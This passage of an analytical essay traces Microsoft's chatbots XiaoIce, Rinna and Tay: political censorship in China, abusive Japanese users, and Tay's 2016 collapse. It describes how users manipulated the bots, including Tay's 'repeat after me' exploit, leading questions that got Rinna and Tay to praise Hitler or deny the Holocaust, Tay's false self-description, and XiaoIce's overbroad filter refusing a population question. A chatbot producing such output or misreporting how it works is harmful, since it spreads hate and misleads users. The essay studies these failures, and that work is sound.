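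Political filtering has continued in Chinese chatbots that use newer technology than XiaoIce's. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three leading Chinese chatbots built on large language models gave no information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate whom Global Voices had asked XiaoIce to name in 2014.

### BabyQ and XiaoIce on QQ

In March 2017 Tencent added a version of XiaoIce and another chatbot, BabyQ, to QQ, which had more than 800 million users. BabyQ was a cartoon penguin that the Beijing company Turing Robot had helped develop. A month later China's official news agency, China News Service, called the bots popular but "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", according to BBC Monitoring's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017). By the start of August, users were sharing screenshots of both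 bots giving unpatriotic answers.

BabyQ's answers were more openly hostile to the government than XiaoIce's. When asked whether it loved the Communist Party, it said "No". When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!", it asked whether "such a corrupt and useless political system" could live long. Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017) quotes the second exchange from an image that the agency could not verify. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* also reports that BabyQ defined a patriot as someone who still wanted to be Chinese despite corruption, rising taxes and growing oppression.

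XiaoIce's best-known answer was milder: "My China dream is to go to America." The "Chinese dream" was Xi's slogan for strengthening the nation. When someone asked XiaoIce about patriotism, it replied that it was having its period and wanted a rest, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue*, a reprint of a Financial Times story. Radio Free Asia seems to attribute the remark about America to BabyQ, but it probably confused the two bots, since the Financial Times, Reuters and the South China Morning Post all attribute the remark to XiaoIce.

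XiaoIce's remark would have been difficult to catch with a blocklist. The question repeated a government slogan, and the answer expressed a wish that many people have. Neither contained a forbidden word, and the answer was offensive only as a reply to the question. To catch it, a filter would have had to process the two together and detect an insult that depended on Chinese politics.

Turing Robot had a very large blocklist, but BabyQ still got into trouble over an obvious political question. A company representative told This Week in Asia (*My China Dream is moving to the United States*) that the list contained more than 100,000 sensitive words related to politics, violence and sex. Turing had censored such conversations since it launched its chatbots. The government had not told it to, he said, "but we have our concerns". The list may not have applied fully to the version on QQ, or it may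 have missed some phrasings.

Turing appears to have corrected its bot within days. The Financial Times had reported that a test bot on Turing's website answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party. When Reuters tried the bot on the same site on 4 August, it replied, "How about we change the topic".

Reports conflict on when XiaoIce left QQ. BusinessLIVE reported that it was still answering users there on Wednesday 2 August, after BabyQ had gone. The Register's *Off-messenger* (2017), citing the Financial Times, says both bots were available until that Wednesday. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) cites a Financial Times report from Thursday that Tencent had taken both offline. Most likely, Tencent removed BabyQ first and XiaoIce on Wednesday or Thursday, and the Financial Times updated its story. Tencent had confirmed both removals by Friday.

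Tencent never gave a reason for removing the bots, saying only that other companies provided them and that it was adjusting the services, which would resume "after improvements". This Week in Asia could not establish whether Tencent had acted on its own or on government orders. Radio Free Asia mentioned online claims that the internet police had called in BabyQ's programmers to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning, but did not confirm them. Qiao Mu, an independent expert on censorship, was not surprised by the removal because "companies don't want to get into trouble", a motive that does not require an order.

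The origin of XiaoIce's answer is also uncertain. A person had probably written the line about America, perhaps as a joke. Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur in Shenzhen, told Radio Free Asia that the bots might have misbehaved because they had access to data from outside China's controlled internet, or because they had learned from the people who talked to them. If the line came from a Chinese website or user, censorship had failed to remove political irreverence from XiaoIce's sources, just as it had failed to remove sexual talk.

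Mischief by users seems to have played a part. BBC Monitoring cited non-state media as saying that the bots were not programmed for tricky political exchanges, so mischievous users targeted them. This is further evidence against the popular account of polite Asian users, because people in China also tried to make a Microsoft bot say forbidden things and posted the results. Nothing in the reports suggests a coordinated attack, however.

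The content a chatbot had to avoid differed by country. An American tester would have seen nothing wrong with a chatbot saying it dreamed of going to America, but in China that statement was apparently enough to get XiaoIce removed from QQ. A developer who tested XiaoIce only for racism, obscenity and threats could have judged it safe and still had it taken down.

The removal did not affect XiaoIce's accounts on other platforms, where it remained careful. The WeChat version told Reuters that it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. Asked about Taiwan, it replied, "What are your dark intentions?" When Business Insider asked it about patriotism for *Tencent removed Microsoft's Chinese AI chatbot after it posted unpatriotic messages* (2017), it replied "$_$!". When a Weibo user asked what had happened to the QQ version, it said, "What an odd question." These exchanges took place after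 the scandal had begun, so Microsoft may already have tightened its filters.

Caution made XiaoIce less useful even for harmless questions. When asked for China's population, the WeChat version gave no number and called China the nation it most deeply loved. The mention of China may have been enough to trigger a prepared answer. The more subjects a filter covers, the more ordinary questions will get unhelpful answers like this one.

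Observers disagreed about how such restrictions would affect Chinese chatbots. Qiao told This Week in Asia that they might put an end to bots designed for fun, since few people would want one that repeated the People's Daily, the official party newspaper. Wang Qingrui, an independent internet analyst, told Reuters that having to learn the authorities' rules as well as how to speak was "pushing AI to a new level". XiaoIce's average session did not get shorter over the next year, which gives Qiao's prediction little support. However, that average covered several countries and many kinds of conversation, some of which, such as talking about a break-up, may rarely have triggered the political filter.

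### The suspension of 2019

Tencent suspended XiaoIce's WeChat account in the summer of 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that Tencent had posted a notice on the account's page saying XiaoIce had violated a regulation on public accounts. Tencent did not say what the bot had done. The functions of the account and its mini program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, stopped working. *To Tighten Online Speech Censorship, WeChat Bans Microsoft's Chinese Chatbot* (Harin, 2019), published on 8 July, places the suspension in early July or shortly before. RADII's *Tech Chatter* also reported that followers saw a suspension notice, and that searching for the account on WeChat returned nothing.

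Some Weibo users guessed that XiaoIce had said something political, partly because of the 2017 removal. That is plausible but unproven. Tencent's complaints in 2014 were about spam, privacy and lewd language, and any of these could have come up again. Neither Tencent nor Microsoft answered the newspaper's questions.

Because no offence was stated, outsiders could not tell whether better filters would have prevented the suspension. Microsoft could change what XiaoIce said, but Tencent decided whether its users could reach the bot. Being on several services gave Microsoft some protection, as it had in 2014, when Weibo offered XiaoIce another platform, but this was less help to people who had come to rely on the bot through WeChat. One Weibo user wrote that XiaoIce would still be "my wife" when it got out of jail. The independent XiaoIce company announced the bot's return to WeChat in September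 2021, more than two years after the suspension.

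## Rinna in Japan

The evidence that Chinese users were rude to XiaoIce is mostly anecdotes and screenshots, but there are counts for Japan. In March 2016, the month of Tay's launch, Wu and four colleagues on Microsoft Japan's team published a four-page paper on Rinna. They listed the phrases that users typed most often, with "die" near the top.

Microsoft launched Rinna on LINE on 31 July 2015. Within a week, more than 280,000 people had added it as a "friend", LINE's word for a contact, according to The Japan Times (2015). The total reached 1.26 million within a month and about 2.12 million by the end of the year. Ken Sano, a business development manager at Microsoft, told the newspaper that Rinna had generated 15 times as much traffic as the company expected.

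### How Rinna chose a reply

Rinna shared a framework with XiaoIce and also began mainly as a retrieval system. In *一般ユーザとの雑談会話のためのAIチャットボット*, Sawada (2021), who worked on Rinna at Microsoft and then at its successor company, writes that people chatting for fun say too many different things for staff to prepare an answer to each. The team instead built a huge, searchable index of possible replies, full of slang, emoticons and emoji.

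According to Wu and colleagues, each message joined a queue, and a central program passed it to a component for text, sound or images. Another part of the system kept the answers in order, which allowed Rinna to send two in a row. When asked whether it had eaten breakfast, for example, Rinna could reply that it had eaten some bread and then ask whether the user was still hungry.

For text, a ranking program looked for the stored message-and-reply pair that best suited the user's message. It used four kinds of measurement:

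- It treated messages and replies as if they were two languages, and estimated how likely the words of one were to "translate" into the words of the other.
- It counted the characters, words and phrases in the reply.
- It represented every word as a list of 200 numbers, added up the lists for each sentence, and compared the totals.
- It used a neural network to compare the two sentences as wholes.

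The neural network turned the message into a list of numbers, q, and a reply into another list, r, then calculated their cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Each training example paired a message with its real reply, r+, and a wrong one, r−, and training adjusted the network to make cos(q, r+) − cos(q, r−) as large as possible. For the message "I'm hungry", if "What do you want to eat?" scores 0.8 and "The train was late" scores 0.1, the difference is 0.7. The team had no collection of wrong replies, so it used replies to other messages that shared no words with the real reply.

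This training taught the network to separate relevant replies from irrelevant ones, but not decent replies from offensive ones, because the wrong examples were merely off-topic. An insult that people often send in reply to another insult could score very well. Wu and colleagues do not describe any filter for offensive replies, though in such a short paper the omission hardly proves that Rinna lacked one.

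Rinna also had a program that used statistical machine translation, an older technique than neural generation, to "translate" the user's message into a reply. Wu and colleagues do not say what share of replies came from this program.

They state that all of Rinna's language came from public websites, by way of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If that is right, an insult typed to Rinna in a private chat could not reappear in its replies to other people. The Japan Times reported that Rinna remembered its interactions with users and built up a bank of personal data, and Sano said that Microsoft kept chat logs but could not tie them to a specific person. These statements can all be true, since a company can keep logs to study its users without adding them to the bot's store of replies. Microsoft must have kept some record to count the phrases.

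### Persona, games and love advice

Rinna's profile picture showed a girl in school uniform with her back to the camera. The persona was partly a way of coping with weak technology. Sano said that Rinna sometimes gave an unrelated answer, "but because it's a high school girl, you forgive it". Sawada similarly argues that an unnatural reply is less jarring from a Japanese schoolgirl because schoolgirls there have a reputation for inventing expressions. In a 2019 interview with Avex, a Japanese entertainment company, the program manager Kazuna Tsuboi gave a more flattering reason, saying the team had looked for the kind of person who is easiest to talk to.

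Rinna gave users some strange answers. When one asked whom it looked like, Rinna said that people had compared it to a Mexican salamander and that it had not been pleased. When The Japan Times asked Rinna whether Microsoft was behind the program, it sent a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a love heart. Microsoft Japan also would not answer the question, although Rinna's first message to every new user named the company as its operator.

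*Microsoft Japan's AI Girl Rinna Appears in Live-Action TV Special* (Sherman, 2016) describes Rinna's "machine gun talk" and quick, harsh responses. Some users still became fond of it within days. One wrote that he felt as if he had a girlfriend, and another that he was no longer lonely. The press described these admirers as young men, but Wu and colleagues estimated from users' conversations that about 40% of users were female. LINE gave Microsoft no figures on users' sex, so this estimate depends on how well a program could guess it from their writing.

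Rinna could also wake users in the morning, guess a dog's breed, recognise a television programme from its sound, and join a group chat. Its games included counting sheep, playing detective, and shiritori, in which each word must begin with the last syllable of the previous one. Each word in shiritori counts as an exchange, so Rinna's CPS of about 19 reflects games as well as conversation.

Its love-advice feature was very popular. Users answered several questions about someone they liked, and Rinna estimated how much that person liked them back. One question was whether the person laughed at whatever the user talked about. Users could answer in their own words, which made the answers harder to classify. "Yes" means the same thing after almost any question, but "they do laugh" only makes sense after the one about laughing. A classifier for the particular question therefore scored each answer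 from 0 for no to 1 for yes. If the score was near 0.5, a general classifier then tried to classify the answer.

When people checked 200 of these judgements, 89% were correct. That is good for a single answer, but if the errors were independent, Rinna would have understood all of a user's answers to five questions only about 56% of the time. The test measured whether Rinna could tell a yes from a no, not whether its advice was good. The feature recorded several hundred thousand uses a day around Christmas 2015, so hundreds of thousands of people or more may have tried it.

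### What users typed to Rinna

Wu and colleagues published the 30 commonest phrases and gave the frequency of each as a percentage of the commonest, "yeah". These are some of them:

| Phrase | Meaning | Frequency relative to "yeah" |
|---|---|---|
| うん | Yeah | 100% |
| は？ | Huh? | 62.6% |
| りんな | Rinna | 47.3% |
| しね | Die | 37.4% |
| はい | Yes | 26.0% |
| 死ね | Die, in another spelling | 18.4% |
| まんこ | Vulgar word for the female genitals | 13.5% |
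| ちんこ | Vulgar word for the male genitals | 12.0% |
| きも | Gross | 11.9% |
| ごめん | Sorry | 11.0% |
| すき | Like or love | 10.7% |
| 好き | Like or love, in another spelling | 10.3% |

Counting both spellings of "die", users told Rinna to die 55.8% as often as they said "yeah" to it. The figure for "like" or "love", also in both spellings, was 21.0%, so users typed "die" more than two and a half times as often. Wu and colleagues did not add the spellings together, but they remarked on how common "die" was and named making users more satisfied as their next challenge.

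The table exaggerates the hostility somewhat. It seems to count whole messages rather than individual words, because it lacks several particles that appear in almost every long Japanese sentence. Insults are short and people word them alike, so they rank high in such a count. A kind message such as "Thanks for listening to me yesterday" has hundreds of variants, none of which would reach the top 30. One angry or bored user can also send "die" 50 times. Some users probably meant their insults as jokes, particularly since Rinna's character was fairly rude too.

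Wu and colleagues also classified users by their feelings towards Rinna and found about three times as many positive users as negative ones, though they do not report how accurate the classification was. Taken at face value, the result means that about a quarter of the users with a clear attitude disliked the bot. Even if nine in ten of Rinna's friends had been neutral or had never written to it, a quarter of the rest would have been about 53,000 people.

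The popular account is therefore wrong about Japanese politeness, at least on LINE, where many users were abusive or obscene. The counts must come overwhelmingly from LINE, since Rinna had joined Twitter only at the end of 2015 and had about 30,000 followers there. Almost nobody else saw the abuse, though some of it may have happened in group chats, in front of friends. In a one-to-one chat, a user who told Rinna to die had no audience to impress, and if Rinna's language came only from public websites, the message did not change its replies to anyone else.

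### The Twitter account

Rinna's Twitter account offers a fairer comparison with Tay. Both were Microsoft bots that presented as young and female, and both were replying publicly on Twitter in the same week of March 2016.

Some of Rinna's tweets were not replies. On 22 March it complained of hay fever, in Japanese misspelled to suggest a blocked nose, and the next day it announced that its dream was to wipe out all Japanese cedar pollen. SoraNews24, an English-language site about Japan, reported that many people wondered whether a human was running the account. Wu and colleagues' diagram of the system includes a "proactive" component, which might have started conversations, but a seasonal joke with a matching photo looks more like the work of staff.

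The account also answered ordinary users, sometimes by name. It is unclear whether people had to follow Rinna to get a reply, as Microsoft had required with XiaoIce on Weibo. Wu and colleagues give only the account's name, approximate starting date and number of followers.

SoraNews24 claimed that Rinna became an otaku, an obsessive fan of things like anime, by learning from its Japanese users. The site concluded from the contrast with Tay that people get "the technologically groundbreaking artificial intelligence chatbot we deserve". This is the clearest version of the popular account, but the evidence for it is poor. SoraNews24 did not show that Rinna learned from anyone's replies, and Wu and colleagues' statement about public websites suggests that it did not. A bot that took its language from the Japanese web would have picked up plenty of anime without learning from its followers. The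 article also presented Rinna as a recent release that "almost immediately" became a cheerful anime lover, although it had been talking to the public for almost eight months.

Japanese users also tested Rinna with questions about Hitler as soon as they heard about Tay. Kotaku, a video game website, translated several of the exchanges and reported that such questions seemed to have appeared only in the previous 24 hours. The linguistics blog Language Log dates the article to 25 March, two days after Tay's launch.

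Rinna did badly. At first it gave a few nonsensical answers about green onions. When a user wrote "Heil Hitler", it replied "Heil Brocken", possibly a reference to a character in the wrestling manga *Kinnikuman*. Then, told to praise Hitler, it answered "I love [him]". Asked whether he was a relative, it said it seemed so. Other users asked whether it respected Hitler or considered him a god, and it said yes. But when asked whether it hated Hitler, it answered, "I hate Hitler as well."

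The last answer suggests that Rinna was agreeing with whatever the question implied. A retrieval system would be expected to fail this way if it scored replies for relevance and had no fixed opinions to check them against. Users probably hadn't taught Rinna to admire Hitler, since a bot that had learned to praise him should not have agreed so readily that it hated him. However, Kotaku translated only a handful of exchanges, which someone had picked because they were striking, so they don't show how often Rinna answered this way.

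Whatever the cause, Rinna had praised Hitler in public within about two days of Tay's launch, and it stayed online. Microsoft's technology in Japan was evidently vulnerable to the kind of question that embarrassed the company in America, and Japanese users were willing to ask it. They seem to have started because of the news about Tay. Nothing in Kotaku's report suggests a coordinated attack, so Rinna probably faced much less pressure than an organised group could have applied, and its good reputation survived partly because few people tried hard to damage it.

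### The "depressed" blog

In October 2016 Rinna made headlines again, this time for appearing to want to die. The breakdown was almost certainly fiction, though Resonate's *Microsoft Japan’s A.I. teenage chatbot Rinna has fallen into deep, suicidal depression* (2016) presented it as fact.

On Monday 3 October, the broadcaster Fuji TV launched a blog about Rinna's "debut" as an actress. Rinna was to appear that Saturday in *Yo nimo Kimyō na Monogatari* (*Tales of the Unusual*), a long-running series of eerie stories, in a segment called "Friends Forever". The early posts said that Rinna was enjoying the filming, had got everything right on the first take, and thought it might become a "super actress". Then the blog said that all this had been a lie. It said Rinna had made mistake after mistake and nobody had helped, including its friends on LINE and Twitter and the person reading the blog.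 The last post said that Rinna hated everyone and wanted to disappear.

In *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed*, Brown acknowledged that the posts could be a marketing trick, but also linked them to the Hitler replies as a sign that Rinna behaved unpredictably. He quoted Rinna's reply that it loved Hitler but left out its reply that it hated him. He also wrote that Rinna had only "a limited run" on Twitter and LINE that spring, although it had been on LINE since the previous summer and was still active on Twitter.

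Chiel was more sceptical in *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression*. He noticed that Rinna was still chatting happily with fans on Twitter while its blog posts were despairing. He asked Microsoft Japan who had written the posts, and bet that it was "someone distinctly human".

There are good reasons to agree with him. The blog was part of the publicity for an eerie drama. Somebody had to design the page so that dark text flooded it and it reloaded as readers scrolled down. Sherman, writing before the broadcast, hinted that anyone who scrolled down might find "a few surprises". The posts also formed a story in which later ones exposed earlier ones as lies, whereas the system that Wu and colleagues describe found or composed short replies to messages. Neither Microsoft nor Fuji TV seems to have named the writer. Rinna's software may have supplied an odd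 phrase, but people surely created the plot, timing and page design.

The blog therefore isn't evidence of how Rinna behaved when people talked to it, and it doesn't belong on a list of chatbot failures alongside Tay. It was still questionable advertising. Some users had said that Rinna made them less lonely, and Rinna's own Twitter account was used to invite its followers to read a blog that blamed them for failing to notice Rinna's misery.

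### Singer, graduate and company

Rinna made its debut as a rapper in 2016, and in 2018 it learned to sing with the help of advice and sample recordings from users of the music app nana. Users clearly shaped what Rinna did in this case, but in a project that Microsoft had set up for that purpose. Rinna "graduated" from high school in March 2019, which Sawada explains as a way of presenting technical improvements as a girl growing up. It signed a recording contract with Avex on 1 April, and by May it had 7.8 million registered users.

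Rinna switched from retrieving replies to generating them with a neural network. At first, the network used only the user's latest message, so it tended to lose track of the conversation. The team then added what it called an empathy model, which sorted each message into one of five types, such as a question, a greeting or a new topic, and predicted which type of reply should follow. If a user said she had failed an exam, the model might predict that a question should come next, and the generator would write one. Microsoft (2018) said the purpose of this "Empathy Chat" was to keep a conversation going for as long as possible. At the same time, the company showed an experimental phone app in which Rinna commented aloud on what the camera showed.

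Rinna remained unpredictable even as its technology improved. Tsuboi told Avex that Rinna had once suddenly started "mouthing off" to her, which she traced to the data her team had given it. She added that Rinna had no set rules for its responses, though she may only have meant that nobody wrote them by hand, since she was explaining how it learned from large amounts of data. Two years later, Sawada still listed contradictions as an unsolved problem. Rinna might say it liked something and later say it disliked it, much as it had with Hitler in 2016.

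Rinna's developers left Microsoft in 2020 to form rinna Co., Ltd., which gradually expanded beyond its schoolgirl character. With a large pretrained model, the team needed only a few hundred to a few thousand examples to reproduce a character's way of speaking. The company released キャラる, an app that let people create AI characters without writing code, and published a Japanese version of the language model GPT-2. It later sold custom language models to other businesses. According to BabyTech.jp's *Kopel launches "Kopeln Home," an AI dialogue service implementing rinna's LLM*, one of these models runs a service in which people talk aloud with AI characters that remember earlier conversations.

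It is hard to tell how well the company was doing by 2026. The last definite count of Rinna's own users was 7.8 million in May 2019, before its developers left Microsoft, and it may include many people who had stopped writing to the bot.

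## Tay in the United States

Microsoft released Tay on the morning of Wednesday 23 March 2016, when XiaoIce and Rinna were already well established in Asia. Americans could talk to Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, according to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016). Most of the public evidence comes from Twitter, where the scandal took place.

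Microsoft aimed Tay at people aged 18 to 24 and made it talk like a flippant 19-year-old. Its tagline was "Microsoft's AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill", meaning that it would not hold back. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that it told jokes, shared horoscopes, played Two Truths and a Lie, and asked for selfies so that it could give "fun but honest comments". Journalists who tried it in the first hours found it funny, sometimes confusing, and willing to be rude or take sides. Some rudeness was evidently part of the design. XiaoIce's developers used its persona to keep out bullying replies, whereas Tay's persona gave users a reason to test how far it would go.

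Tay's language came partly from public data, which Microsoft said it had anonymised, and partly from staff, including improvisational comedians. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticises Microsoft for never describing the data more precisely. The company also invited people to make the bot "smarter" by chatting with it. One of the developers told BuzzFeed on launch day that this meant Tay would learn to speak to people in a "more appropriate" way (Walker, 2016).

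### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet was "hellooooooo world!!!", with a picture of the globe in place of one "o". According to Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), it signed off about 16 hours later with "c u soon humans need sleep now". Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* puts the sign-off shortly after midnight on Thursday, while Wired reports that Tay was offline by Wednesday evening. Both are probably right, because midnight in New York is 9 p.m. at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. If so, Tay started at about 8 a.m. New York time.

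MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets while it was online, or about 100 a minute. Tay also gained more than 50,000 followers, who could tweet at it or send it private messages.

The order of events during the day is less certain. Users began asking Tay about race and politics. Wired reported that within hours it was echoing Donald Trump on immigration, writing that Hitler was right and agreeing that the 9/11 attacks were probably an inside job. Tay also used expletives about Zoe Quinn, a game designer already targeted in Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Quinn posted a screenshot and remarked that it had taken people only hours to ruin the bot.

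Some of these people were at least loosely organised. Neff and Nagy cite press reports that traced the effort to /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan known for provocation. The journalist Ethan Chiel found that users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, were sharing screenshots of their private chats with Tay and explaining how to make it repeat offensive sentences. This kind of attack can happen without a leader or a plan, as long as someone posts a trick that works. It is unclear how many people took part or how much of Tay's worst output they caused. Chiel wrote that the boards were not solely to blame.

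Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked users who had provoked them, according to Quartz. Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 tweets on the account at the end of April, some 3,000 fewer than on the day after the launch. If the gap consists of deletions, Microsoft removed about 3% of what Tay had written, or about three tweets a minute over 16 hours. This is only a rough guide to how many tweets were offensive, because Tay posted more during a brief return on 30 March, and Microsoft may have missed some offensive ones.

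### Copied sentences, picture comments and Tay's own replies

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever came next. James Vincent of The Verge searched Tay's tweets the next day and concluded that many of the worst had come about this way, in an article reproduced on Zeus News. Neff and Nagy describe a user who got Tay to repeat the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan. Walker called the function a poorly conceived piece of programming. The copied tweets are evidence that Tay lacked an adequate filter, but they don't show that it had absorbed anyone's views.

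Tay's comments on photographs that users sent failed in a different way. Neff and Nagy report that people used this feature to get inappropriate comments about Hitler. A program that detects a face without recognising whose it is might compliment a photograph of Hitler as it would any selfie. It is not publicly known whether Tay's software made exactly this mistake. A blocklist could miss such a mistake because the user need not type an offensive word and the comment may not contain one. In a conversation among bot makers published by Autostraddle, one argued that Tay's problem was the context in which people saw its output, not the bad words in it.

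In other tweets, Tay supplied the offensive content itself. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. It compared President Obama to a monkey, according to the Fortune article *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2018). It also wrote that the comedian Ricky Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". In another tweet, Tay apologised for being slow and said it had only just worked out that the Moon landings were a hoax.

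These replies were Tay's own only in the sense that the user had not dictated them. The Moon tweet reads like a joke that a person once wrote, so Tay may have retrieved it. The Gervais tweet jumbles ideas that few people would put together, so a neural network may have composed it. Outsiders can't check either guess. Wired reported that Tay "likely" used neural networks, based on what AI researchers said and what Microsoft had published.

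The Holocaust reply is the most shocking of these, but it may have had a mundane cause. "It was made up" is a common answer when someone asks whether something happened, as with a rumour about a singer. A program that chose replies for how well they matched the form of the question could pick it even if none of its input contained Holocaust denial. New America makes a related point, that Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and find words associated with it but had no knowledge of the event. The tweet was still antisemitic, but it isn't good evidence that somebody had taught Tay antisemitism.

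### How much Tay learned in a day

The usual account is that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist within hours. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and Snopes wrote, perhaps with irony, that Tay had proved beyond doubt that it could learn something. Quartz more cautiously said it was unclear how much Tay had "learned" from hateful users, since many of its remarks resulted from people goading it.

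Microsoft encouraged the stronger version, both through the promises on its website and by telling journalists on Thursday that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Ftrain's *Tay, This Week's It Bot* reports that Tay itself, when asked which database it used, replied that talking with humans was its only way to learn. That reply is nearly worthless as evidence, since it was false (Tay had learned from public data before anyone talked to it) and staff may have written it for the persona. Microsoft's statement is better evidence, but it doesn't specify what changed inside the program, or when.

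The best evidence that Tay took in users' words came two years later from Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft research manager. Vanian reports, apparently from an interview with him, that the company had no safeguards to limit the type of data Tay would "absorb and build on". However, the wording is Vanian's, and it doesn't settle whether what users typed reached other users on the same day.

Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, described a possible mechanism to Wired. He thought Tay continuously added new data, including the exact conversations people had with it. He reasoned that Tay could not otherwise have discussed the day's news. That is reasonable, but a bot can also get news from websites without storing anything its users say. Mortensen had not worked on Tay, and Wired presented his account only as likely.

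The strength of the evidence differs for each way Tay could have reproduced users' words. Tay certainly repeated text on command. It probably also remembered some details about individual users, as Microsoft had promised, but each user's details would affect only that user. It is plausible that Tay stored sentences from one user and reused them with another. Nothing public shows that Microsoft retrained a neural network on the abuse during those 16 hours.

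Tay may not have needed to learn this behavior. Rinna praised Hitler that same week, apparently by agreeing with leading questions, and Tay may have done the same.

Tay's logs could show whether it learned from its attackers. If it did, its answers to a neutral question such as "What do you think of Hitler?" should have been worse in the evening than in the morning, even when the users asking had taken no part in the abuse. The comparison would need many answers from each period, because chatbots often vary their replies. Distinctive phrases would be stronger evidence. If a user typed an odd insult at noon and Tay sent it to a stranger at three, Tay had almost certainly stored the phrase, unless Tay and the user had both found it on the same website.

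Several people asked for roughly this kind of information. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wanted Tay to return and explain the source of each of its tweets. A bot maker in the Autostraddle conversation suggested attaching a note to each reply on how the bot had learned it. Either measure would have shown the public which tweets were copies, and might have made it less fun for people to pass off their own words as Tay's.

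### Two explanations from Microsoft

On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published Microsoft's first detailed explanation, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and said the team had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Then, he wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

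Horvitz gave Vanian a much less flattering account in 2018. He said Microsoft had released Tay without planning for how it would behave in "the open world". He had asked his senior language-processing staff to investigate, and they quickly found that the developers had overlooked basic practices for chatbots. Vanian adds that even programs more rudimentary than Tay usually blocked a list of offensive words.

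| | Peter Lee, March 2016 | Eric Horvitz, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Filters, user studies and stress tests | No plan for how Tay would perform in the "open world" |
| What went wrong | An oversight that left Tay open to one specific attack | The team missed basic practices, and nothing limited what Tay absorbed |
| Role of users | A coordinated attack exploited the weakness | Pranksters attacked, but the weakness was elementary |

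The accounts are at least partly compatible. Tay did have some filters. According to New America, it gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Somebody at Microsoft had therefore considered the harm a careless reply on a sensitive subject could do. But Tay had no adequate safeguard for a subject as well known as the Holocaust. A team can filter and test extensively and still miss something basic, particularly if its testers use the bot as the designers intended.

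Lee and Horvitz differ over how serious the failure was. Lee described one hole in a system his team had otherwise prepared well, while Horvitz described a system nobody had made ready for the public. The variety of Tay's output fits Horvitz's account better. Blocking "repeat after me" would have stopped the copied slurs, but not the comments on Hitler's picture or the reply about the Holocaust, unless they all somehow came from the same flaw.

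Horvitz was also admitting something that embarrassed his employer, which makes him more credible. But Microsoft was running several newer chatbots by 2018, so he had an interest in describing a humbling mistake from which the company had since learned. Lee was writing two days after the launch, perhaps before the investigation had finished.

Lee called the problem a "critical oversight" but did not identify the vulnerability. A spokesperson may have hinted at it earlier, on Thursday, by blaming a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. This could mean the picture comments, the repeat function or simply Tay's ability to reply to people. *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) suggests a broader problem, that Tay didn't understand what people said to it. If so, fixing a single flaw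 would not have been enough, because Tay would have gone on replying to things it didn't understand.

### The accidental return

Tay came back on Wednesday 30 March, a week after its launch. Microsoft had promised to restore it only when engineers could "better anticipate malicious intent", but said it had put Tay online by accident during testing. At first Tay behaved more sensibly, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft's racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016). Then it tweeted about taking drugs in front of the police and repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest".

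That line looks like an editorial response for users who send messages too quickly. The tweets included Tay's own username, so Tay may have treated each one as a new message to itself, detected that messages were arriving too fast, and sent the warning again. The scandal had made Tay famous, so the tweets went out to more than 210,000 followers, four times as many as it had the day after the launch. Microsoft stopped the spam by making the account private.

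The loop did little harm and did not require an attack on Tay, but Microsoft had put a notorious bot in front of 210,000 people by mistake, so it did not have firm control over the bot's release. The episode therefore supports Horvitz's account more than Lee's.

### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) noted that press coverage focused much more on the people who had talked to Tay than on the people who had designed it. Wired ran a headline blaming its readers. Many of the articles said that Microsoft should have taken precautions, but their headlines rarely mentioned the designers.

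Neff and Nagy found a similar pattern among Twitter users. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and sorted them by theme. In one group of tweets, Tay was a victim, an innocent program that reflected an ugly society. In another, it was a threat, and people mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy chose tweets that discussed Tay's actions and personality and do not report how many fell into each group, so their study can't show which view was more common. Neither view puts much blame on Microsoft, because the first blames society and the second treats the technology as beyond anybody's control.

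Neff and Nagy reject both. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when people and a program act through each other. Tay relied on users to produce its tweets, and through it they reached many more people in Microsoft's name than they could have alone. What users believed Tay was for also shaped what it did. Microsoft had built Tay to entertain, but many users saw it as an objective reflection of humanity or a toy to break. The idea explains why inspecting the code alone would not have predicted the outcome. It is less helpful for assigning blame, because showing that everyone's actions were entangled does not settle who should have acted differently.

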